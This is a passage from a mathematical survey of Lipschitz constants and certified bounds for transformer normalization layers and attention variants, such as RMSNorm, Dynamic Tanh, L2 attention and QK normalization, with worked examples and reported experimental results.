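$$J=\frac1r\Big(I-\frac{yy^{\top}}d\Big).$$

The Jacobian's eigenvalue is $1/r$ in every direction perpendicular to $x$. Along $x$ it is $\epsilon/r^3$, because $\|y\|^2/d=1-\epsilon/r^2$. For tokens much larger than $\sqrt\epsilon$, this eigenvalue is almost zero because dividing by $r$ nearly cancels any change in length.

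The norm of $J$ is therefore $1/r$. It is largest at $x=0$, so the Lipschitz constant is $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, which is 316 for $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and 1,000 for $\epsilon=10^{-6}$. For example, if $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and every coordinate of a token equals 0.001, changing their sign moves every output coordinate from 0.30 to $-0.30$, which is about 300 times the input change.

With $\epsilon=0$, the output for every nonzero token has RMS 1. The outputs for $x$ and $-x$ therefore stay the same distance apart however small $x$ is, so the map is discontinuous at zero. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed this form of layer normalization in *LipsFormer* and concluded that it has no Lipschitz constant. Practical implementations use a positive $\epsilon$, which makes the constant finite but large.

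### The quadratic constraint

RMSNorm is the gradient of the function $d\cdot r$. This function is convex because $r$ is the length of the vector $(x/\sqrt d,\sqrt\epsilon)$. By the Baillon–Haddad theorem, RMSNorm is co-coercive with constant $\sqrt\epsilon$:

$$\langle\Delta y,\Delta x\rangle\;\ge\;\sqrt\epsilon\,\|\Delta y\|^2 .$$

A direct calculation gives a stronger inequality. Let $r$ and $r'$ belong to the inputs $x$ and $x'$. Substituting $x=ry$ and $x'=r'y'$ gives

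$$\langle\Delta y,\Delta x\rangle=\frac{r+r'}2\,\|\Delta y\|^2+\frac{r'-r}2\big(\|y'\|^2-\|y\|^2\big).$$

Since $\|y\|^2=d(1-\epsilon/r^2)$ increases with $r$, the last term is never negative. Dropping it and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\langle\Delta y,\Delta x\rangle\ge\frac{r+r'}2\,\|\Delta y\|^2,\qquad \|\Delta y\|\le\frac2{r+r'}\,\|\Delta x\| .$$

For $\epsilon=0$, the second bound is known as the Dunkl–Williams inequality.

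If both tokens have RMS size at least $r_0$, the Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\sqrt{r_0^2+\epsilon}$. For $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the bound is about 95 at $r_0=0.01$, 10 at $r_0=0.1$ and 1 at $r_0=1$. Bounding the Jacobian along the line segment between the two tokens would not prove this bound, because the segment can pass through zero even when both tokens are far from it.

A certificate around a known input requires the size of only one token. If $r=1$ for that token, then $\|\Delta y\|\le2\|\Delta x\|$ for any other token, however small. If the perturbation's RMS size is at most 0.1, then $r'$ is at least about 0.9 and the factor falls to 1.05.

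RMSNorm treats each token separately, so an optimizer can give each token its own weight. The weights allowed within a token depend on the kind of constraint. In a single run, RMSNorm multiplies every coordinate of a token by the same number $1/r$. As with the uncertain gains described earlier, the weights can therefore form a full matrix $\Lambda$, and $y^{\top}\Lambda(x-\sqrt\epsilon\,y)\ge0$ holds for every symmetric $\Lambda$ without negative eigenvalues.

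A constraint on the difference between two runs must give all coordinates of a token the same weight. For example, suppose $d=2$, $\epsilon$ is negligible and the token is $(1,-1)$, so $r=1$. A small step $t(2,-1)$ changes the output by $t(0.5,0.5)$. The inner product of the input and output changes is $0.5t^2$ with equal weights, but with weights 1 and 3 it is $-0.5t^2$, which violates the constraint.

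### The learned gain and the mean

The same example shows why a program should treat the learned gain $g$ as a separate step. With $g=(1,3)$, the output changes by $t(0.5,1.5)$, whose inner product with the input change is $-0.5t^2$. This is negative, so RMSNorm with its gain is not co-coercive in general. The gain is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, so a program can merge it with the weight matrices that follow. The gain multiplies the Lipschitz constant by at most $\|g\|_\infty$, its largest entry in absolute value.

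Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the coordinates by multiplying $x$ by $P=I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, and then applies RMSNorm to $Px$. The outputs have mean zero, so $\langle\Delta y,\Delta x\rangle=\langle\Delta y,P\Delta x\rangle$, and every inequality above still holds with $r$ computed from $Px$. The underlying convex function is again $d\cdot r$. Emadi derives the Jacobian before the gain is applied, $\frac1r(P-yy^{\top}/d)$, and the Lipschitz bound $\|g\|_\infty/\sqrt\epsilon$.

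This Jacobian has an additional zero eigenvalue, because adding the same number to every coordinate leaves the output unchanged. Now $r$ depends on the standard deviation of the coordinates instead of their RMS size. A token with a large norm can therefore be in the steep region if its coordinates are nearly equal, so $r_0$ must be a lower bound on the standard deviation.

### How small tokens get

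A certificate for all texts needs an $r_0$ below the smallest $r$ of any token that can reach the layer, but the available evidence describes typical tokens. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the inputs of layer normalization against its outputs in trained image, speech and image-generation models. Each token's points lie on a straight line with slope $1/r$, so the line is steeper for tokens whose coordinates vary less. They also observed that activations in deeper layers tend to have larger standard deviations. This suggests that the steep region matters less in later layers, but an average over many tokens gives little information about the smallest $r$.

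Emadi states that a product of layer-normalization Jacobians shrinks with depth if, at every layer, each token's standard deviation exceeds the largest gain by a fixed factor. The experiments do not test this condition, so they do not give a value for $r_0$.

The architecture sometimes provides a lower bound on a token's RMS size. In a pre-norm block, attention acts on normalized tokens, so its output has RMS size at most some fixed $B$. A token of RMS size $s$ therefore has RMS size at least $s-B$ after the residual addition. This bound is useful only if $s$ is larger than $B$, and the possible reductions add up from block to block.

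A designer can also raise $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the Lipschitz constant is 10 for all inputs, but small tokens no longer reach full size. For example, a token of RMS size 0.1 leaves the layer with size 0.71 instead of almost exactly 1.

### A bounded domain for attention

Attention and SwiGLU both need bounded inputs to have a finite Lipschitz constant, and normalization provides them. For normalization with a gain $g$ and a learned shift $\beta$, Emadi bounds the RMS size of the output by $\|g\|_\infty+\|\beta\|_\infty$. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) describe the set of normalized tokens, with $\epsilon$ omitted, as an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the layer's parameters. They note that attention receives normalized tokens whether normalization comes before it or after the previous residual addition.

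Normalization followed by attention therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, which attention alone does not have. But the constant can be very large. For one head whose weight matrices have norm 1, with $d=1{,}024$ and $d_K=64$, Emadi's bound for attention on normalized tokens is 257. Multiplying by 316 for the normalization gives a bound of about 81,000 for the two together.

The true constant can be about half of this. Kim and colleagues' proof uses a zero token with large, opposite tokens around it. Normalization leaves the zero token at zero and rescales the large tokens to length $\sqrt d$. If the weight matrices preserve the direction of the large tokens, the derivative of attention at the zero token approaches $d/\sqrt{d_K}=128$ in a long context. Normalization multiplies a small movement of the zero token by 316, so the derivative of normalization followed by attention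 is about 40,000. If every token had RMS size at least 1 before normalization, the bound of 257 would hold for the two layers together as well.

Castin and colleagues absorb the gain of RMSNorm into the query, key and value matrices, which turns normalization into a projection onto the unit sphere. They then propose their attention bound for tokens of length at most 1 as a bound on RMSNorm and attention combined. However, this bound covers only the attention step and omits the sensitivity of the projection, which is $1/\|x\|$ for a token $x$ and grows arbitrarily large as $x$ approaches zero.

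### Bounding the variance one coordinate at a time

The variance is another difficulty for verifiers that bound one operation at a time, because they compute it as a sum of separate squares. Ataei uses this as the simplest example of the loss described in the previous section. If a token moves by $\delta$ within a ball of radius $\rho$, the second-order part of its variance is $\|P\delta\|^2/d$, which is at most $\rho^2/d$.

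Each coordinate of $P\delta$ can reach $\pm\rho\sqrt{1-1/d}$, so, as in the disc example, separate linear bounds on the $d$ squares add up to at least $(d-1)\rho^2$ at the centre. Dividing by $d$ gives $(d-1)\rho^2/d$, which is $d-1$ times the true maximum. In GPT-2 small, where $d=768$, the factor is 767.

The factor applies only to the second-order part, so its effect depends on the size of the perturbation. If the token has standard deviation 1 and the perturbation has RMS size at most $\kappa$, the largest possible variance is $(1+\kappa)^2$, but the coordinate-by-coordinate bound is $1+2\kappa+767\kappa^2$. At $\kappa=0.01$ the largest variance is 1.02 and the bound is 1.10. At $\kappa=0.05$ they are 1.10 and 3.02.

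The lower bound on the variance remains nearly tight, since tangent lines to the squares give $1-2\kappa$, close to the true value of $(1-\kappa)^2$. A verifier can therefore still show that the token stays away from the steep region, but it must allow for values of $1/r$ much smaller than any that occur. Bounding the length of the whole vector avoids this looseness, because the triangle inequality places the standard deviation between $1-\kappa$ and $1+\kappa$.

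### Dropping the division

Havens and colleagues replaced layer normalization with a projection that has Lipschitz constant 1 and a bounded output. The projection therefore avoids the steep region and keeps the domain bounded.

Qi and colleagues remove the division altogether. Their CenterNorm computes

$$g\odot\frac d{d-1}\,Px+\beta .$$

CenterNorm is linear apart from the constant shift, and its Lipschitz constant is $d/(d-1)$ when the gain is 1. The factor $d/(d-1)$ is a heuristic to offset the shrinking caused by $P$. Keeping the Lipschitz constant small after training requires limiting the gain. Because its output grows with the input, CenterNorm no longer gives attention a bounded domain. Qi and colleagues also replaced dot-product attention with a form that normalizes queries, keys and values.

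Qi and colleagues trained the smallest LipsFormer on ImageNet for 100 epochs without the usual learning-rate warmup. The network reached 81.6% accuracy with CenterNorm and 80.3% with no normalization, but training with layer normalization did not converge. They attribute the failure to inputs with almost no variance, though a comparison of accuracies cannot confirm this. Other transformers train well with layer normalization, usually with warmup.

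After 300 epochs, LipsFormer reached 83.5%, 83.8% and 84.6% in three sizes, compared with 82.7%, 83.6% and 84.2% for CSwin, the architecture it builds on. These gains come from several changes at once, and the LipsFormer models are slightly larger.

### Squashing each coordinate

Zhu and colleagues noticed that the combined plot of all tokens' inputs and outputs often looks like a hyperbolic tangent, although each token contributes a straight line. They replaced normalization with Dynamic Tanh,

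$$g\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is one learned number per layer. Each output coordinate depends only on the matching input coordinate. For positive $\alpha$, the slopes before the gain lie between 0 and $\alpha$, so the classical slope restriction applies and LipSDP can give every coordinate its own weight. The output has the same size limit as that of layer normalization, and the Lipschitz constant is $\alpha\|g\|_\infty$ for all inputs.

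The constant is small at the start of training, when $g$ is 1 everywhere and $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default. For the LLaMA language models, Zhu and colleagues found that the best initial $\alpha$ was 0.8 in attention blocks and 0.2 elsewhere at 7 billion parameters, and 0.2 in attention blocks and 0.05 elsewhere at 70 billion. Training can change $\alpha$ and $g$, but one can compute the final constant from the weights without any assumption about the smallest token.

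The table compares models trained with the original normalization and with Dynamic Tanh. Each language model was trained on 200 billion tokens. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated images and those of real images.

| Model | Measure | Original normalization | Dynamic Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, base | ImageNet accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| Vision transformer, large | ImageNet accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% |
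| Diffusion transformer, XL | FID, lower is better | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large (speech) | validation loss | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| LLaMA, 70 billion parameters | training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The LLaMA models with Dynamic Tanh also matched the originals on average over 15 language tasks at all four sizes tested, but they needed a tuned initial $\alpha$ and an additional learned scale after the embedding layer.

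*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm by decoupling the coordinates. The diagonal entries of RMSNorm's Jacobian are $\frac1r(1-y_i^2/d)$. If $r$ were a constant $c$, the function with this slope would be $\sqrt d\tanh\big(x_i/(c\sqrt d)\big)$. The paper also introduces a coordinatewise function based on an inverse square root, which matches the effect of real normalization on extreme values more closely than Dynamic Tanh does.

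Another successor, Derf, uses the error function, $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)$. Its slope is at most $2\alpha/\sqrt\pi\approx1.13\alpha$, so it fits the same constraint. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that Derf, found in a large search over coordinatewise functions, outperforms layer normalization, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences. Coordinatewise functions also simplify other analyses. *SCALAR* (2025), a study of how learned features interact in toy language models, uses Dynamic Tanh to make the Jacobian of the feedforward block practical to compute.

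The bounded output seems to matter for training as well as for certificates. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the hyperbolic tangent with the identity and kept $\alpha$, the base vision transformer reached 61.0% accuracy before training diverged. With two other squashing functions, it reached 82.2% and 81.6%. LipsFormer trained without squashing in its normalization layers, but it multiplied each residual branch by a small learned factor that started at 0.2. Training diverged when this factor started at 0.4.

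## Attention variants with bounded logits or a finite Lipschitz constant

Normalization gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant by bounding its inputs, but this constant can be in the tens of thousands. Other designs change the attention formula itself. Some are Lipschitz for all inputs, while others only limit the logits, which helps training but leaves attention without a finite Lipschitz constant.

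### L2 attention

Standard attention becomes arbitrarily steep at a token at zero, whose logits are all zero however far apart the other tokens are. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the dot product with a distance:

$$a_{ij}\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|W_Qx_i-W_Kx_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d_K}}\Big).$$

The squared distance equals $\|q_i\|^2-2q_i^{\top}k_j+\|k_j\|^2$. The term $\|q_i\|^2$ is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. L2 attention is thus dot-product attention with doubled logits and a penalty on keys with large norm. For the scalar tokens $0$, $10$ and $-10$, with all weights equal to 1, the token at zero gives each of the others an attention weight of about $e^{-100}$. The derivative of its output falls from 67 under dot-product attention to about 1.

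The penalty works only if the query and key matrices are equal. Suppose the query is twice the token and the key is the token itself. If two tokens are at $t$ and $3t$, the first token's query is $2t$, which is at distance $t$ from both keys, so both tokens get equal attention weight for every $t$. The derivative of the first token's output with respect to the second token is $\tfrac12-t^2$, which is unbounded. With $W_Q=W_K$, a token's query is at distance zero from its own key, so a distant token gets much less weight than the token itself.

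Kim and colleagues also multiply the averaged tokens by $G=W_Q^{\top}W_Q/\sqrt{d_K}$ before applying the value matrix. Without this factor, two tokens with nearby keys could still be arbitrarily far apart in directions that $W_Q$ ignores, so a small shift in attention weight could change the output by any amount. Kim and colleagues see little harm in the factor because a free value matrix follows it. But the factor makes the values linear functions of the keys, so a head can pass on only the features it uses to compare tokens.

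The proof bounds the mean squared distance between a token and the tokens it attends to. With $y_j=W_Qx_j/d_K^{1/4}$,

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\|y_j-y_i\|^2\;\le\;c_n,\qquad c_n\,e^{c_n+1}=n-1 .$$

A single distant token has almost no weight, but many of them together can have a large total weight. At the maximum, all the other tokens are at the same squared distance, $1+c_n$. The value of $c_n$ grows slightly more slowly than $\log n$. It is 4.4 for 1,000 tokens and 10.5 for a million.

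In the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant of a layer with several heads is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt{d_K}}\,(4c_n+1)\,\|W_O\|\sqrt{\sum_h\|W_Q^h\|^2\|W_V^h\|^2},$$

which grows as $\sqrt n\log n$. If the largest change in any coordinate measures both input and output, the bound grows only as $\log n$. For one head with $d_K=64$, 1,000 tokens and weight matrices of norm 1, the Euclidean bound is 74. It holds for inputs of any size. Kim and colleagues also searched for the steepest input of a one-dimensional head with 100 to 1,000 tokens. The steepest slope they found grew at nearly the same logarithmic rate as the upper bound for changes in single coordinates, which suggests that no proof could remove the logarithm.

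They then trained character-level language models on the Penn Treebank, a small English corpus. In one version they divided L2 attention by the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, so that the constant is at most 1. The table gives the best test loss with a fixed learning rate.

| Layers | Dot product | L2, $W_Q=W_K$ | L2 divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
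| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

Dividing by the bound raises the loss at small depths, but adding layers removes most of the increase. With a tuned learning-rate schedule, L2 attention with separate query and key matrices performed about as well as dot-product attention, and setting $W_Q=W_K$ made performance slightly worse. The drop was the same when the models had equal numbers of parameters, so it is not due only to having fewer parameters. The version with separate matrices has no finite Lipschitz constant, so its good result doesn't show how much performance is lost by requiring a certificate.

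Kim and colleagues divided attention by its Lipschitz bound to make layers invertible. If $f$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1, repeating $x\leftarrow y-f(x)$ recovers the input of $y=x+f(x)$. *Attentive Contractive Flow with Lipschitz Constrained Self-Attention* (Mukherjee, Patro and Namboodiri, 2021) uses this approach in generative image models that need exact inverses. Its formula multiplies the divided attention by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds the input. The argument for invertibility needs $|\gamma|<1$, but the formula sets no limit on $\gamma$.

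### Dividing the logits by the size of the input

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested a method by Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux that keeps the dot product. Let $u$ be the Frobenius norm of all queries together, $v$ the length of the longest key and $w$ that of the longest value. The logits are

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i^{\top}k_j}{\max(uv,\,uw,\,vw)} .$$

Dividing by the maximum keeps the logits between $-1$ and $1$ because the maximum is at least $uv$. A change in a query alters the logits at a rate of at most $v$ divided by the maximum, and the resulting shift in weight moves values of length up to $w$. The maximum is also at least $vw$, which limits this effect to 1, and the $uw$ term does the same for changes in keys. Mukherjee and colleagues quote a bound of $e^{\sqrt3}+2\sqrt6$, or about 10.6, for any context length when there are equal numbers of queries and keys. This bound must apply to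 changes in the queries, keys and values rather than the tokens, because a larger value matrix makes even a plain average more sensitive to the tokens.

The drawback is that attention becomes almost uniform in a long context. If 1,000 queries have the same length, each is $\sqrt{1{,}000}$ times shorter than $u$, so no logit exceeds 0.032 in absolute value. The largest attention weight in a row is then at most 6.5% above the smallest, and the head does little more than average its values.

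Results on images were mixed. On CIFAR-10, one of the generative models scored 3.28 bits per dimension without attention (lower is better), 3.34 with L2 attention and 3.05 with the divided dot product. On handwritten digits the order was reversed: 0.97 without attention, 0.90 with L2 attention and 1.14 with the divided dot product. To obtain a contraction, the head's output has to be divided by the bound. Mukherjee and colleagues write that they divide the score function, which is not enough because the head still averages the values when all scores are zero.

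In 2023, Ye, Ma and colleagues, in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, combined the distance with a division by input size:

$$s_{ij}=-\frac{\alpha\,\|W_Qx_i-W_Kx_j\|^2}{\|Q\|_F\,\max_l\|x_l\|},$$

where $Q$ contains all the queries and $\alpha$ is a chosen constant. They state a bound on the rate of change of the attention weights that is proportional to $\alpha/\|X\|_F$. This bound has no finite maximum, since it grows without limit as the input approaches zero. Their bound for a whole layer also uses this figure as if it were the Lipschitz constant of the attention output, although the output depends on the values too.

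The formula has a more serious problem when the queries vanish but the tokens do not. Suppose the tokens are $(\eta,1)$ and $(\eta,-1)$, the query is the first coordinate, and the key and value are both the second. For small $\eta$, the first logit minus the second is $2\sqrt2\,\alpha\,\eta/|\eta|$. With $\alpha=1$, as $\eta$ goes from negative to positive, the weight on the first token jumps from 0.06 to 0.94 and the output from $-0.89$ to $0.89$. The map is therefore discontinuous at $\eta=0$ and has no Lipschitz constant, even on a bounded set. Adding a positive constant to the denominator would remove the jump.

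Ye and colleagues wanted classifiers whose confidence matches their accuracy, and their experiments support the design for that purpose. With a six-layer transformer, their design reached 85.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.9% and 63.0% for standard attention. At an accuracy of about 85% on CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.018, compared with 0.066 for dot-product attention, 0.048 for L2 attention and 0.028 for cosine attention. In a search over four values of $\alpha$ on CIFAR-100, accuracy was lowest (56.4%) at $\alpha=1$, which has the smallest stated constant, and highest (66.0%) at $\alpha=100$.

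### Cosine attention

LipsFormer, the vision transformer that replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm, also replaces the dot product. Qi and colleagues rescale every query, key and value to a length just below 1, for example

$$\hat q_i=\frac{W_Qx_i}{\sqrt{\|W_Qx_i\|^2+\epsilon}},$$

and compute $o_i=\nu\sum_ja_{ij}\hat v_j$ with logits $\lambda\,\hat q_i^{\top}\hat k_j$. The logits are then cosines of angles, multiplied by $\lambda$. Both $\lambda$ and $\nu$ can be fixed or learned.

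Since cosines lie between $-1$ and $1$, $\lambda$ limits how much weight any one token can receive. With $\lambda=1$ and 1,000 tokens, the maximum is about 0.7%. Giving one token 99% of the weight requires $\lambda$ of at least 5.75, and this minimum grows logarithmically with the context length.

Qi and colleagues proved the Euclidean bound

$$\frac{2\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big(n(n-1)\lambda\|W_K\|+(n-1)\lambda\|W_Q\|+n\|W_V\|\Big).$$

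LipsFormer's upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of its attention is 2.4 billion with 100 tokens, weight matrices of norm 1, $\nu=1$, $\lambda=12$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$. Ye and colleagues used the last three settings for this form of attention in their comparison. LipsFormer's guarantee also applies only at the start of training, unless the designer limits the learned parameters afterwards.

In the 100-epoch ImageNet test without warmup, replacing cosine attention with L2 attention lowered LipsFormer's accuracy from 81.6% to 81.3%, and replacing it with dot-product attention made training diverge. However, LipsFormer uses CenterNorm, which does not bound the size of the tokens, so the divergence does not show how dot-product attention behaves after layer normalization or RMSNorm.

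### Limits on the logits in large models

Developers of large models have mostly kept the dot product and limited its magnitude to make training more stable. Very large logits saturate the softmax, which then passes back little gradient.

QK normalization, which Henry and colleagues proposed in 2020, rescales queries and keys but not values. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, uses it. If queries and keys have an RMS of 1 and the head dimension is 128, each has length $\sqrt{128}$. Dividing their dot product by $\sqrt{128}$ then gives a logit of at most $\sqrt{128}\approx11.3$ in absolute value.

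This is a weak limit on the attention weights. Two logits can differ by 22.6, so one weight can be $e^{22.6}$, or nearly 7 billion, times another. Even in a context of a million tokens, a token with the highest possible logit would receive 99.98% of the weight if all the other logits were at the minimum. Learned gains on the queries and keys can loosen the limit further. The limit is still useful for verification because it gives every logit a finite interval that holds for any input.

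The Gemma 2 language models use soft-capping, which replaces each logit $s$ with $c\tanh(s/c)$ and so keeps it between $-c$ and $c$. The cap acts on each logit separately and has slopes between 0 and 1, so a semidefinite program can give each logit its own weight at this step. But when a token is zero, all its logits are zero, and the cap has slope 1 there. The derivative at that point is the same as without the cap, so Kim and colleagues' proof still applies.

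Kimi K2, a language model from 2025, uses QK-Clip, which scales down a head's query and key weights, instead of its logits, when the head's largest logit exceeds a threshold during training. The trained model computes ordinary dot-product attention. Smaller weights reduce the Lipschitz bound of attention on any bounded set, but the threshold applies only to logits that occurred in training, and other inputs can produce logits above it.

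QK normalization does not make attention Lipschitz either, for two reasons. First, the values can still be arbitrarily large. Consider a query token at $(1,0)$ in a long context, with the other tokens split equally between $(0,R)$ and $(0,-R)$. After rescaling to length 1, the keys are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Moving the query token to $(1,\delta)$ changes the logits by $\pm\delta$ and the output by about $R\delta$, where $R$ can be any number. Second, normalization is steep near zero, with slope $1/\sqrt\epsilon$.

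The next table gives the derivative at a scalar token equal to zero, again in a long context with the other tokens split between $R$ and $-R$. All weights and logit scales are 1, normalized scalars have absolute value at most 1, and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$.

| Attention | Derivative | $R=10$ | $R=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | $R^2$ | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Dot product with soft-capping | $R^2$ | 100 | 1,000,000 |
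| QK normalization | $R/\sqrt\epsilon$ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cosine attention | $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| L2 attention | about 1 | 1 | 1 |

QK normalization makes this worst case 100 times worse for moderate tokens. It replaces quadratic growth in $R$ with linear growth but starts with a much steeper slope.

### Conditions that suffice together

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for all inputs if four conditions hold together:

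- the values have bounded length;
- every normalization has $\epsilon>0$;
- the factor that multiplies the normalized query-key product, including any learned gain, is bounded;
- the softmax temperature is a fixed positive number.

To compute a constant, suppose that queries, keys and values have lengths of at most $r_q$, $r_k$ and $r_v$. Let $\ell_q$, $\ell_k$ and $\ell_v$ be the Lipschitz constants of the maps that produce them from a token, and let the logits be $\lambda q_i^{\top}k_j$ at temperature 1. By Emadi's argument for tokens of bounded length, if every token moves by at most $\delta$, the output of each token moves by at most $L\delta$, where

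$$L=\ell_v+\lambda r_v\,(r_k\ell_q+r_q\ell_k).$$

The formula does not depend on the context length, and it gives 250,000 for cosine attention with the settings above. Converting to the Euclidean norm of the whole sequence multiplies this by $\sqrt n$, which gives 2.5 million for $n=100$ tokens, about a thousandth of Qi and colleagues' bound. The result is still large almost entirely because of the factor $1/\sqrt\epsilon=10{,}000$.

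In a pre-norm transformer, normalization before the attention layer already bounds the values, so adding QK normalization satisfies the conditions, but it can make the Lipschitz constant larger. For one head with $d=1{,}024$, $d_K=64$, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound for changes in the normalized tokens is 257 without QK normalization and about 20,000 with it. The Lipschitz constant itself also increases, since the derivative can reach about 10,000 at a token whose query is zero. This token can be full-sized, because $W_Q$ maps 1,024 coordinates to 64 and therefore sends many full-sized tokens to zero.

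With the same arrangement of tokens, the derivative at a query of RMS size $r$ is about $32/r$ with QK normalization and 128 without it. Normalization therefore reduces sensitivity when $r$ exceeds 0.25, which includes queries of ordinary size. A certificate that assumes nothing about the queries must also cover smaller ones.

A larger $\epsilon$ removes this problem. In *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, Pethick (2026) sets $\epsilon$ in the normalization layers to the square of the gain, which gives RMSNorm a Lipschitz constant of 1. Doing the same for queries and keys, with gain 1 and $\epsilon=1$, lowers the bound in the example from 20,000 to 65. The drawback, as with RMSNorm, is that small queries no longer reach full size.

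### Balanced and gated attention

Pethick's own certificate does not use QK normalization. It requires normalized inputs, limits on the weight matrices and Sinkhorn attention, which rescales the attention map until its columns as well as its rows sum to one. Such a matrix has norm 1, which removes the factor $\sqrt n$ of ordinary attention maps. The bound is

$$(1+2Be^{4B})\,\|W_V\|\,\|W_O\|$$

for any context length, where $B$ reflects the limits on the inputs and on the query and key matrices. It is 1.3 times the two norms at $B=0.1$, 110 times at $B=1$ and nearly 5 billion times at $B=5$, so it is useful only for small $B$.

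Exact balancing is also impossible in a model that generates text. Only the last token can attend to the last token, so the last column of the attention map has a single nonzero entry, which must equal 1. The last token then attends only to itself. The same argument applies to each earlier token in turn, so every token attends only to itself.

Pethick also covers gated attention, which multiplies each coordinate of the attention output by a sigmoid of a linear function of the token. Because a sigmoid has slope at most 1/4, the gate adds at most $Mr_a/4$ to the Lipschitz constant, where $r_a$ is the length of the longest row of the gate matrix and $M$ is an upper bound on the length of the attention output. The certificate therefore requires a limit on the gate matrix's row lengths, but not on its largest singular value. In a recent large training run, the open language-model project Marin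 saw the norms of its attention gates grow and added weight decay to them. Pethick suggests limiting the row lengths instead.

### Attention as a gradient step

Attention over a fixed memory is the gradient of a convex function if its keys and values match. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, turn this into a layer that takes one step of gradient descent. For a query $x$ and context tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$,

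$$\Gamma(x)=x-\eta\sum_ja_jAy_j,\qquad a_j\propto e^{x^{\top}Ay_j} .$$

The same matrix $A$ determines both the logits and the values. With the context fixed, the Jacobian with respect to the query is $I-\eta C$, where $C$ is the covariance of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of $C$ lie between 0 and $\max_j\|Ay_j\|^2$. If $\eta\le2/\max_j\|Ay_j\|^2$, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between $-1$ and $1$, so the layer, including its residual connection, has Lipschitz constant at most 1 in the query.

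The minus sign is essential. With memory vectors $1$ and $-1$, the layer computes $x-\eta\tanh x$, whose slope lies between $1-\eta$ and 1. A standard residual connection would add the average instead of subtracting it, giving a slope of up to $1+\eta$. The gradient step always moves the query away from the vectors $Ay_j$ it attends to, so one layer cannot copy an attended vector into the query.

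The limit on $\eta$ also keeps the steps of selective layers small. A layer moves the query by at most $\eta\max_j\|Ay_j\|$, which is at most $2/\max_j\|Ay_j\|$. If the largest logit is $S$, then $\max_j\|Ay_j\|$ is at least $S/\|x\|$, so the query moves by at most $2/S$ times its length. For $S=11.3$, that is less than 18%. Large changes to the query therefore require many layers or nearly uniform attention.

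The constant of 1 does not cover changes in the context. Furuya and colleagues measure those with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that tokens must move to turn one context into the other. They prove that the Lipschitz constant in this distance is finite but give no value. The constant can be large, because moving one of $n$ tokens by $\delta$ gives a Wasserstein distance of only $\delta/n$, while that token may have much of the attention weight. For example, if one token has logit 5 and 22,000 others have logit $-5$, the first has half the attention weight. With $A$ equal to the identity, moving that token at right angles to the query then changes the output by about $11{,}000\,\eta$ times the Wasserstein distance.

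Furuya and colleagues' networks alternate attention steps with similar feedforward steps, $x-\tau W^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$ with $\tau\le2/\|W\|^2$. Their main theorem is that, on a closed and bounded set of inputs, these networks can uniformly approximate any scalar-valued function with Lipschitz constant 1 in the query and $C$ in the context, to any accuracy, while obeying the same two limits. In this sense, the architecture adds no restriction beyond the limits themselves, but the limits exclude some useful behaviour, such as switching abruptly from one token's value to another's when the query moves slightly.

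The proof shows that the maximum and minimum of two such networks are also such networks, and that these networks can match any two prescribed values the Lipschitz limits allow. A version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem then gives the approximation. This method does not extend to vector outputs, because vectors have no natural maximum.

The theorem does not give the number of layers or coordinates an approximation needs, and the paper reports no experiments. The theorem bounds the network's true Lipschitz constants, but the linear maps at the input and output can have any norm, so a certificate computed from the weights could be much larger than the constant the theorem guarantees. Furuya and colleagues add that the allowed step size in each layer depends on the range of that layer's inputs, which is hard to estimate in a deep network.

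## How the bounds grow with context length

A certified bound on attention can grow with the number of tokens $n$, and so can the time needed to compute it. Whether the bound grows depends mainly on how one measures a change in a sequence of tokens.

### One token that every query reads

Suppose all $n$ queries attend only to the same token, and the values equal the tokens. If this token moves by $\delta$, all $n$ outputs move by $\delta$. The input change has Euclidean norm $\delta$ and the output change has norm $\sqrt n\,\delta$, which is $2\delta$ for four tokens and $1{,}000\,\delta$ for a million.

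The growth comes from many queries reading one token. For fixed attention weights and token movements $\varepsilon_j$,

$$\sum_i\Big\|\sum_ja_{ij}\varepsilon_j\Big\|^2\;\le\;\sum_j\Big(\sum_ia_{ij}\Big)\|\varepsilon_j\|^2 ,$$

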